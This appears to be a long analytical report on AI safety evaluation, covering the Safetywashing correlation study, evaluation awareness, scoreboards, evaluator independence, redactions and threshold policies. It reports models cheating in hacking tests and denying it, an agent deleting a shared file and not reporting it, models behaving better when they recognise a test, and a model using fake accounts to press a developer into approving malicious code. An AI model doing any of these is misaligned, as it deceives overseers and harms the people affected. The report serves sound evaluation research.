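One way to check how political a test is would be to give the same answers to graders chosen by two rival governments and see how often they agree. High agreement would show that the score does not depend on which government does the marking. The test would still reflect values, since somebody has to decide how much weapons matter compared with, say, discrimination, and how many harmless chemistry questions a model may refuse. Graders would often disagree on broad categories. Both governments oppose terrorism, for example, but they disagree about which groups are terrorists. Graders would disagree about "bias" even within the United States, where NIST's framework still recommends diversity measures that the 2025 order treats as a source of bias.

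A government can agree that something is dangerous and still not test for it. The 2025 Chinese standard dropped the general section in which TC260 had warned about self-copying AI and weapons, and its list of 31 risks that companies must test for mentions neither.

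## Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Even if American and Chinese officials agreed on a safety test and how to mark it, a high score could be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. A more capable model may score higher simply because it interprets the questions better. A developer can train a model on similar questions, as China's standard suggests companies do. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would.

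Safety benchmarks have multiplied quickly. Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey that found about 46 percent of the relevant safety benchmarks came out in 2023, and 15 more datasets followed in the first two months of 2024. Few of the designers of these benchmarks had checked whether the scores measured anything beyond general ability.

### Ranking models by ability and by safety

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic check of whether safety benchmarks measure safety. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety, which they think researchers can do unintentionally. A company under pressure from regulators wants to look responsible, and a researcher who needs a grant may describe ordinary work as safety work.

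They began with a table that had one row for each of 26 chat models and one column for each of 12 ability benchmarks, such as MMLU and school mathematics problems. They rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. Then they calculated the table's first principal component. This is a set of weights w, one per test, chosen so that the weighted sums spread the models as widely as possible. The ability score of model i is

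scoreᵢ = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂,

where Bᵢⱼ is its rescaled result on test j. This single number captured 70.8 percent of the variation in the table, because models that do well on one ability test usually do well on the others. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Finally, they compared the order of the models by ability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. For n models without ties it is

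ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If the five models ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 by ability come 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 in safety, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8, or 80 percent. Identical orders give 100 percent and reversed orders −100. The researchers also correlated the safety scores with training compute, which they knew or could estimate for 21 of the models. A selection of their results shows how much the tests differ:

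| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with ability (%) | Correlation with compute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long texts | 88.8 | 91.6 |
| ETHICS | recognising moral considerations | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| MT-Bench | answers that an AI judge rates highly | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| GPQA | answering hard science questions | 77.7 | 77.2 |
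| Chatbot Arena | answers that users prefer | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoiding stereotypes | 28.5 | 2.8 |
| Human jailbreaks | resisting tricks written by people | −31.4 | −15.2 |
| MACHIAVELLI | less harmful conduct in text adventures | −49.9 | −31.6 |
| Sycophancy | not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8 | −66.8 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 | −91.1 |

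Some of these benchmarks may not look like safety tests. The study includes Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench because researchers used them to measure alignment, in the sense of how well a model's answers match what people want. But people want competent answers, so a larger model wins more votes. Researchers used QuALITY, like GPQA, in experiments on human supervision of AI.

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated closely with ability. A lab could raise these scores by training a bigger model and then announce progress on safety. Sycophancy got worse as ability increased, so a lab could report better TruthfulQA scores even while its models grew more inclined to flatter users.

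The ethics tests suggest one reason for the differences. ETHICS checks whether a model knows what people consider wrong, whereas MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what a model does when bad conduct is rewarded. Ren and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but warn against relying on it. They found that arguments about what a test should measure had often misled researchers, so they want designers of new safety tests to calculate and publish the correlation.

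A strongly negative correlation between capabilities and safety scores creates a different problem, because less capable models score better. A small model does well on WMDP because it has too little knowledge of biology to help anyone make a weapon, but its developer could advertise that score as evidence of careful safety work.

### Two tests that look alike

BBQ, a test of social bias, has two kinds of questions. Ambiguous questions leave out the information needed to answer, and a biased model fills the gap with a stereotype. Unambiguous questions include the answer in the text, so they mainly test careful reading. Scores on the ambiguous questions had a correlation of −37.3 percent with models' ability, compared with 76.8 percent for the unambiguous ones. The test's designers added the unambiguous questions only for comparison, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported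 results on them as a safety metric.

The choice of formula can have the same effect. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it claims 70 percent confidence. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, in which lower is better. If p is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence c, the score is the average of

(p − c)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose model A is right 90 percent of the time and always claims 80 percent confidence. Its score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Model B is right 60 percent of the time and always claims 60 percent confidence, so its score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Lower scores are better, so B looks much worse even though it is perfectly calibrated. Across the language models in the study, Brier scores had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy. For the calibration term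 alone, the correlation was 20.1 percent.

The Brier score works well for comparing two versions of the same model, and the same defense could apply to many other safety benchmarks. If a lab tests a model before and after safety training, its ability hardly changes, so the difference in score is informative about safety. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers have seldom limited themselves to such comparisons once a benchmark became popular. They prefer tests whose scores cannot rise much through ability alone.

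### What the correlations cannot show

The researchers called a correlation below 40 percent low. They chose this threshold by looking at tests that measure much the same thing. The mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5 percent. The ability benchmarks in the study correlated with each other at 67.5 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points, so the threshold is nearly two standard deviations below that average.

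The cutoff is only a convention, and 26 models are too few to place a benchmark near it firmly on one side. A measured correlation of 40 percent is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 69 percent. So the true correlations may not differ between Discrim-Eval (measured at 33.2 percent) and AdvGLUE++, a test with deliberately altered text (45.8 percent). Benchmarks with correlations near 80 or −80 percent can be classified with much more confidence.

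A low correlation does not make a test good either, as the researchers point out. A benchmark that gave every model a random score would have a correlation near zero and would measure nothing. A high correlation may also have a cause other than ability. Large companies spend more on computing and probably more on safety training too, so their models could do well on tests of both ability and safety even if ability did nothing for safety.

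The hardest objection to answer is that greater ability sometimes makes a model safer. A doctor who relies on a model benefits when it makes fewer false statements, regardless of why it improved. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties can improve with scale, and conclude that safety researchers should work on the problems that larger models will not solve. That is good advice about where to put research money. It doesn't invalidate a TruthfulQA score, but it does mean that a lab should not take credit for safety work when it reports one.

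Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and co-wrote the study, had helped write several of the benchmarks. There is little sign of favouritism in the results. Two of his benchmarks, WMDP and MACHIAVELLI, did well, but so did tests by other groups, and ETHICS, which he also helped write, was among the worst.

### Newer models and agents

All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the tests consist of questions. In newer safety tests, AI agents carry out whole tasks, and the danger lies in their actions. In July 2026 UK AISI reported how often five models had cheated in its hacking tests. It counted breaking the rules or leaving the scope of the task as cheating, for instance by searching the internet for a published solution or attacking the computer that ran the test. All five models cheated at least once, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin,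 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 percent. The Chinese technology site Zhidongxi reported rates of 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. UK AISI thought that cheating depended largely on how a lab had trained its model, and not only on how capable the model was, but five models from two labs are too few to establish this.

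A larger set of results supports the same conclusion. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, a security company, opened a public tracker with 17 safety benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, which means fooling the scoring system instead of doing the job. Each agent goes through 25 scenarios, five times per variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

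*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The models that cheated least are also among the most able, as one would expect if the test partly measured ability. But Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent of runs, while no Gemini 4 model went above 19.5 percent, even though Grok 4.7 scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Argon on the programming benchmark FrontierCode 2.0. Models of similar ability can evidently cheat at very different rates, so ability explains only part of the ranking.

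Cheating on a test may also predict worse behavior elsewhere. Faisal cites Anthropic research, published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

### When a model recognises the test

A test of a model's behavior is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) gave models 1,000 conversations from 61 sources and asked whether each was a test or real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is chance.

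Since then, models have begun to recognize evaluations much more often. In results published with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

Some simple algebra shows why this weakens the inference from test to use. Let q be the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test, a its rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and u its rate in the others. The evaluator measures

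m = qa + (1 − q)u.

In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, so a = 0 and u = m/(1 − q). Suppose the evaluator sees bad behaviour in 1 percent of runs. If the model recognised half of the runs as tests, the rate in the other runs could be as high as 2 percent. That rate could be as high as 10 percent if the model recognised 90 percent of the runs, and 25 percent if it recognised 96 percent.

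This is an upper limit and probably far too pessimistic for most models. A model can consider that something might be a test without being sure of it, and it may behave the same way regardless. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this consistency evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks for it in the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested changes what it does. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examined test transcripts, and a second model judged whether awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found this in 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures are much lower than UK AISI's 96 percent, largely because they measure something narrower, and the two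 organisations also used different tests. cheema complains that Anthropic reported almost nothing about whether awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot correct the safety results for the effect of awareness. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

There is some direct evidence that models behave better when they notice they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions. After the training, o3 acted covertly in 0.4 percent of tests, down from 13 percent. But awareness of being tested also reduced covert behaviour, so part of the improvement may not carry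 over to ordinary use.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes an even simpler experiment. The setting tempted a model to take a forbidden shortcut, and in half of the trial the prompt began with a sentence explaining that this was a benchmark of agent behaviour. The added sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate hardly moved, from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days with one artificial setting and calls it very tentative. Still, a gap of 27 points is large, and the better-behaved model is the one that responded to the warning.

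Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. During a UK AISI hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real.

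Newer models did better in this situation, but UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Training may have improved the models, or they may have noticed they were being tested. The behaviour would look the same in either case, so repeating the test won't show which explanation is right. An evaluator would have to make the test harder to recognise, or change whether the model believes it is being tested and see if its behaviour changes.

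### Do the safety scoreboards agree?

Three public scoreboards measure different things. AILuminate, released in December 2024 by the industry consortium MLCommons, tests a model with 12,000 secret prompts in 12 categories of harm, such as violent crime, self-harm and hate. Other AI models judge the replies. Developers can practise on a further 12,000 public prompts. A system is rated "Very Good" if it gives less than half as many unsafe replies as a reference built from smaller open models, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many. To be rated "Excellent", it must give unsafe replies less than 0.1 percent of the time.

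The AI Safety Index grades companies on matters such as risk assessments, whistleblower policies and plans for controlling very powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, collects the evidence, and a panel of outside experts awards marks from A to F. A company whose model misbehaves could therefore still earn a good grade if it investigates and publishes the problem. In December 2025 no company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe.

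Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the behaviour of models and keeps its test items private. The next table sets its cheating results beside the two other scoreboards and UK AISI's figures. For Gray Swan it uses the newest model from each lab for which a result is given here:

| Scoreboard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate, December 2024 | Very Good | Good | Very Good (Gemma) | – | Good |
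| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C | D | D |
| UK AISI, cheating, July 2026 | 7.8–9.1% | 11.4–14.1% | – | – | – |
| Gray Swan, cheating, December 2026 | 4.1% | 0.8% | 8.0% | 50.9% | – |

Anthropic and OpenAI do fairly well on all the scoreboards, and xAI does badly on both that include it. The order of the top two is less consistent. UK AISI found more cheating by OpenAI's models than by Anthropic's, while Gray Swan found less. They tested different models, and UK AISI used only hacking tasks, so both results may be correct. Gray Swan's margins of error are also wide, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

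A single grade for each lab hides large differences between its models. Google's range from 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash on Gray Swan's scale, and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. The rankings also change from one hazard to another. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads. The open-weight models did poorly on cheating, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) names Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot as their makers.

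Two tests of cheating can disagree about the same models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 percent on Gray Swan's test. On a benchmark that peralice's company is developing, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent. peralice at first thought some of Fable 5.2's cases were grader errors, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code. peralice therefore thought Fable 5.2 lied and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did, which is closer to Gray Swan's result than to the company benchmark's.

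How much safer one model looks than another also depends on whether a scoreboard reports single or repeated attempts. Gray Swan lists the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards and obtains help with chemical weapons, which was 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon, a fourfold difference. If every attempt had the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. After 50 attempts, that would be 51 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 95 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. The single-attempt figures are more useful to a buyer worried about casual misuse, and the 50-attempt figures are more useful to one worried about a patient attacker. Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026 drew such attackers, with 4,508 people making 5.7 million attempts against 26 models. Only 2.8 percent of the attempts worked, but that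 amounted to 157,308 successes.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

### Do grades change what labs do?

It is hard to find a lab that says it changed its practice because of a published safety grade. Between December 2024 and December 2025, OpenAI rose from D+ to C+ in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, and Meta rose from F to D. But the institute revised its criteria during that year, and labs were also preparing for new laws in California and the European Union. Gray Swan's tracker is only a few days old, so it is too early to tell whether labs will respond to it.

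Labs have documented changes that followed incidents and private tests. In April 2025, after users complained, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It then admitted that none of its pre-release tests had tracked sycophancy and promised to add some. Researchers had already published sycophancy tests by 2023, and Ren and colleagues had shown in 2024 that more capable models were more sycophantic.

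Later that year CAISI found two flaws that together let an attacker take over a session of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. UK AISI also sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to product changes. Engineers can learn exactly what to repair from reports like these, but not from a letter grade.

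## Who controls the evaluators, and what protects a test from capture

CAISI and UK AISI found those flaws because OpenAI had given them access that ordinary users do not have, though no law required it to. An evaluator that depends on voluntary access needs the company's goodwill, which gives the company some influence over the results even if it never asks for favourable treatment.

A company or government with a stake in a test can gain control of it by funding it, deciding what the evaluator may examine, choosing the tasks or the evidence, cutting passages from the report, or deciding what happens after a bad result. AI companies have held each of these powers in at least one documented case.

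### OpenAI pays for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, some of which would take a specialist days to solve. Epoch AI collected them from more than 60 mathematicians and announced the benchmark in November 2024, when the best models solved fewer than 2 percent. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent. That day Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

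OpenAI had paid for the problems, but its agreement with Epoch barred Epoch from disclosing this until around the time of the o3 launch. Some of the mathematicians had not known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to about 50 problems, which Epoch withheld. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that the organisation should have been more open. He said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems.

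No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the promise. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it solved only about 10 percent of the problems, but OpenAI had used a different version in December, with more computing power per problem, and the set of problems had changed. In January 2026 Epoch reported that, in the hardest section, GPT-5.2 Pro did better on problems hidden from OpenAI than on those OpenAI could read, which is the opposite of what cheating would produce.

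A hidden set of 50 can only reveal cheating on a large scale, though. Suppose an honest model would solve a quarter of the problems in both sets, 250 visible and 50 hidden. Chance alone gives the difference between its two scores a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.067,

or 6.7 percentage points. A lab that trained on the visible problems could raise its score on them by about 13 points before the gap became statistically significant.

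### Access that a company can withdraw

METR takes no money from AI companies and no gifts from employees of the leading labs. It is funded mainly by donations, and METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But the labs give METR significant free access to their models, and they decide whether its staff can see anything that isn't public.

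METR has been frank about how this affects its work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their best internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. No company could veto the report, but until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the project without public notice. METR wrote that it depended on good relations with the companies and had therefore set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these choices is easy to defend, but they all favour the companies.

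In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison because Anthropic can take back any authority METR has there. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with people from the labs. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

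Gyges is right that METR cannot make Anthropic do anything. The ties are weaker evidence that METR's findings are too kind, since METR has several times published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed. Its terms have also varied from one assessment to the next, as the reviews by METR (2025) and by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, show:

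| Assessment | What the company could do | What METR reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | redact its own report before publication | redactions justified on balance |
| Four companies, February to March 2026 | leave silently, redact non-public information | some supporting details removed |
| Anthropic on misalignment, October 2026 | veto METR's review or redact any part of it | no redactions, minor changes of wording |
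| Anthropic on AI research, November 2026 | redact non-public information | most of the key evidence removed |

### Who picks the evidence

Anthropic writes its own risk reports, so it chooses the evidence in them. The section of its February 2026 report on the danger that AI might automate AI research relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey's sample was too small and its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before taking it over.

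METR was able to do much more in its next assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full time. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

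### What Anthropic removed

METR published the results on 5 November. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing parts. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

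Some numbers remained. They compare the recent speed of improvement of Anthropic's models with the period from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Estimate | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 | 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Same index, analysed in other ways | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 | – |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up. But a reader with only the public evidence could believe almost anything from a barely noticeable acceleration to a near tripling. METR based its narrower conclusion on material that readers cannot check, and says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

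Anthropic says it made the redactions because the evidence could speed up other developers, a reason that is hard to dispute or check. If the documents show how to do AI research twice as fast, publishing them could make the race more dangerous, but Anthropic would also lose its advantage. A company would therefore remove the same pages whether it cared only about safety or only about profit.

Anthropic did not control the conclusion, however. METR could freely share its main findings on risk, which were not reassuring. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that he would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all. He thought METR was implying that the redacted evidence made a stronger case than the published evidence. He also urged Congress to subpoena the full version. A legislature could read the evidence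 without revealing it to competitors, and Anthropic would not decide what the legislature saw.

### Thresholds that companies judge for themselves

Leading labs publish safety policies with thresholds that are supposed to make them take further precautions. One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI's effect on AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the July 2026 version sets two conditions for reaching it. The first is that Anthropic sees, or expects to see, its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that AI is a plausible cause of the difference, rather than, say, more computing power. Anthropic measures the speed, picks the period for comparison and decides whether the conditions are met.

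In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described AI's boost to its research as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this report with its private version, both of which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

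A difference of 0.03 is negligible when the range runs from 1.3 to 3. It matters only because the policy has a threshold at 2, and Anthropic described its result as falling on the side that required less of the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was more favourable. He had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because the August one disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic could have kept to itself.

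In early November Anthropic wrote in its investor prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. On 9 November Anthropic published a report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended the prospectus to declare that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

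The word "expect" makes the threshold easier to reach, so Anthropic evidently wasn't trying to write a rule that would never apply. Investors can also sue over misleading statements in the document that contained the declaration. That may have encouraged more caution than a voluntary safety report does, although there is no direct evidence of it.

Anthropic also decides what happens next. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported in February that the company's revised policy no longer promises to pause development if it thinks its models are unsafe. In late November it did delay pretraining its next model by six weeks, but it chose that length itself. Anyone who designs such a policy faces a dilemma. If crossing a threshold has serious consequences, the company has a strong reason to find that it scored 1.97 and didn't cross it. Milder consequences make it easier for the company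 to be honest, but then less depends on its honesty.

### The White House accord, audits and joint tests

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator each check the monitoring, and an independent board committee receives all the reports.

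The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as telling the companies to police themselves. A company that ignored its auditor would face no penalty, only embarrassment if others found out. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that independent evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic has engaged SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation.

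Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the first US state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law prevents a company from quietly ending the audits, but it does not specify how auditors should judge whether a model is safe. Accounting rules took many decades to develop, and AI auditors in Illinois have about a year to develop theirs. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to talk of auditing, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Labs report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them. She would rather have companies publish their evidence so that researchers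 can work out the standards.

Governments have also begun to test models together. The United States, Britain, the EU and seven other founding members launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, and the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried out a joint test on Meta's Llama 3.1. A 2025 exercise on AI agents focused on how to run such tests rather than on ranking the models. When several institutes give the same tasks to the same model and get different scores, they can trace the difference to settings such as the number of attempts. This makes it harder for a single government to pick the settings that suit it.

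The members are mostly on friendly terms, and China was not among the founders, so their agreement is weak evidence of whether a test favours American labs. The institutes also mostly need a company's consent to examine a model before its release.

### Fixing the test and publishing every score

An evaluator that publishes a dated list of tests before seeing any results can't try one method after another, as World Bank officials did for China's Doing Business rank. The list needs to cover the analysis as well as the tasks. METR's estimate from Anthropic's index could be between 1.1 and 2.9, depending on analytical choices that all seemed reasonable.

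Committing to a test in advance costs little money, but it also commits the evaluator to the test's mistakes. An evaluator that had committed to SWE-bench Verified would have had to keep reporting scores on it after OpenAI found how many of the tasks were broken. It could report a corrected result beside the original, but that would not help if it could guess from earlier results which side the tests would favour, as CAISI perhaps could.

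A ban on withdrawing scores would stop a company from testing many versions and showing only the best, which Arena's rules still permit. It would also have changed METR's four-company project. If Google had left halfway through, readers would have seen a report on three companies and probably assumed that Google had never taken part. Unreported withdrawals are especially misleading because the companies with the worst results have the most reason to leave.

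If evaluators had to publish every score, companies would bring fewer unfinished models to outside testers. OpenAI could fix the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day because CAISI had reported them privately. An evaluator could reduce this effect by publishing how many versions it tested and who dropped out, but not the scores of models that were never released. Neither rule helps unless the tasks are secret, because otherwise a company can run the whole test itself first and submit a model only when it likes the result.

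### Secret questions and public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues give an example of why evaluators hide questions. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none out of ten recent ones. But the owner of a secret test may sell access or advice to the companies it ranks, and outsiders cannot see whether it has adjusted the test to please a client.

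Their solution is to keep a test's content secret and publish its design. The content is the questions, the answer key and the rules for marking and adding up scores. The design is the statement of what the test should measure and the evidence that it does. The American SAT works roughly like this. The College Board, which runs it, keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict students' university grades.

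AI tests are harder to keep secret than school exams. A pupil forgets most of an exam, but an evaluator who tests a model over the internet sends every question to the developer's computers, which can store it. NIST avoids this problem when it tests face-recognition software by running the companies' programs itself, on images the companies never see. But a leading AI lab would be very reluctant to hand over its model's weights for testing the same way. Evaluators therefore have to trust a promise not to keep the questions, as Epoch did with FrontierMath, or use each question only once, which is expensive when a single task takes an expert 40 hours to write.

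Truong and colleagues also draw on economic theory about hiding the weights in an aggregate index. In one model, the organiser announces two possible sets of weights and says it will choose one at random. A risk-averse developer then has to work on everything that either set rewards. This result depends on the model's assumptions, above all that the developer knows its own strengths better than the organiser does. The method also requires developers to place a lot of trust in the organiser. If South Korea's ministry had drawn its weights by lot after the second round, Motif would surely have suspected that officials had looked at the scores first. The ministry could have addressed that suspicion by drawing the weights early and leaving them in a sealed envelope with someone the companies trusted.

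### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and S&P followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie used the interval as a natural experiment in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. Once S&P also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with high expected fees or low credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest.

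This is better evidence than most of what happens when the tested party pays, because both agencies rated the same bonds. It concerns ordinary corporate bonds in the 1970s. The more famous failure involved mortgage securities. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, 83 percent of those that received Moody's top rating in 2006 eventually lost it. Issuers' fees were only part of the reason. The agencies had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

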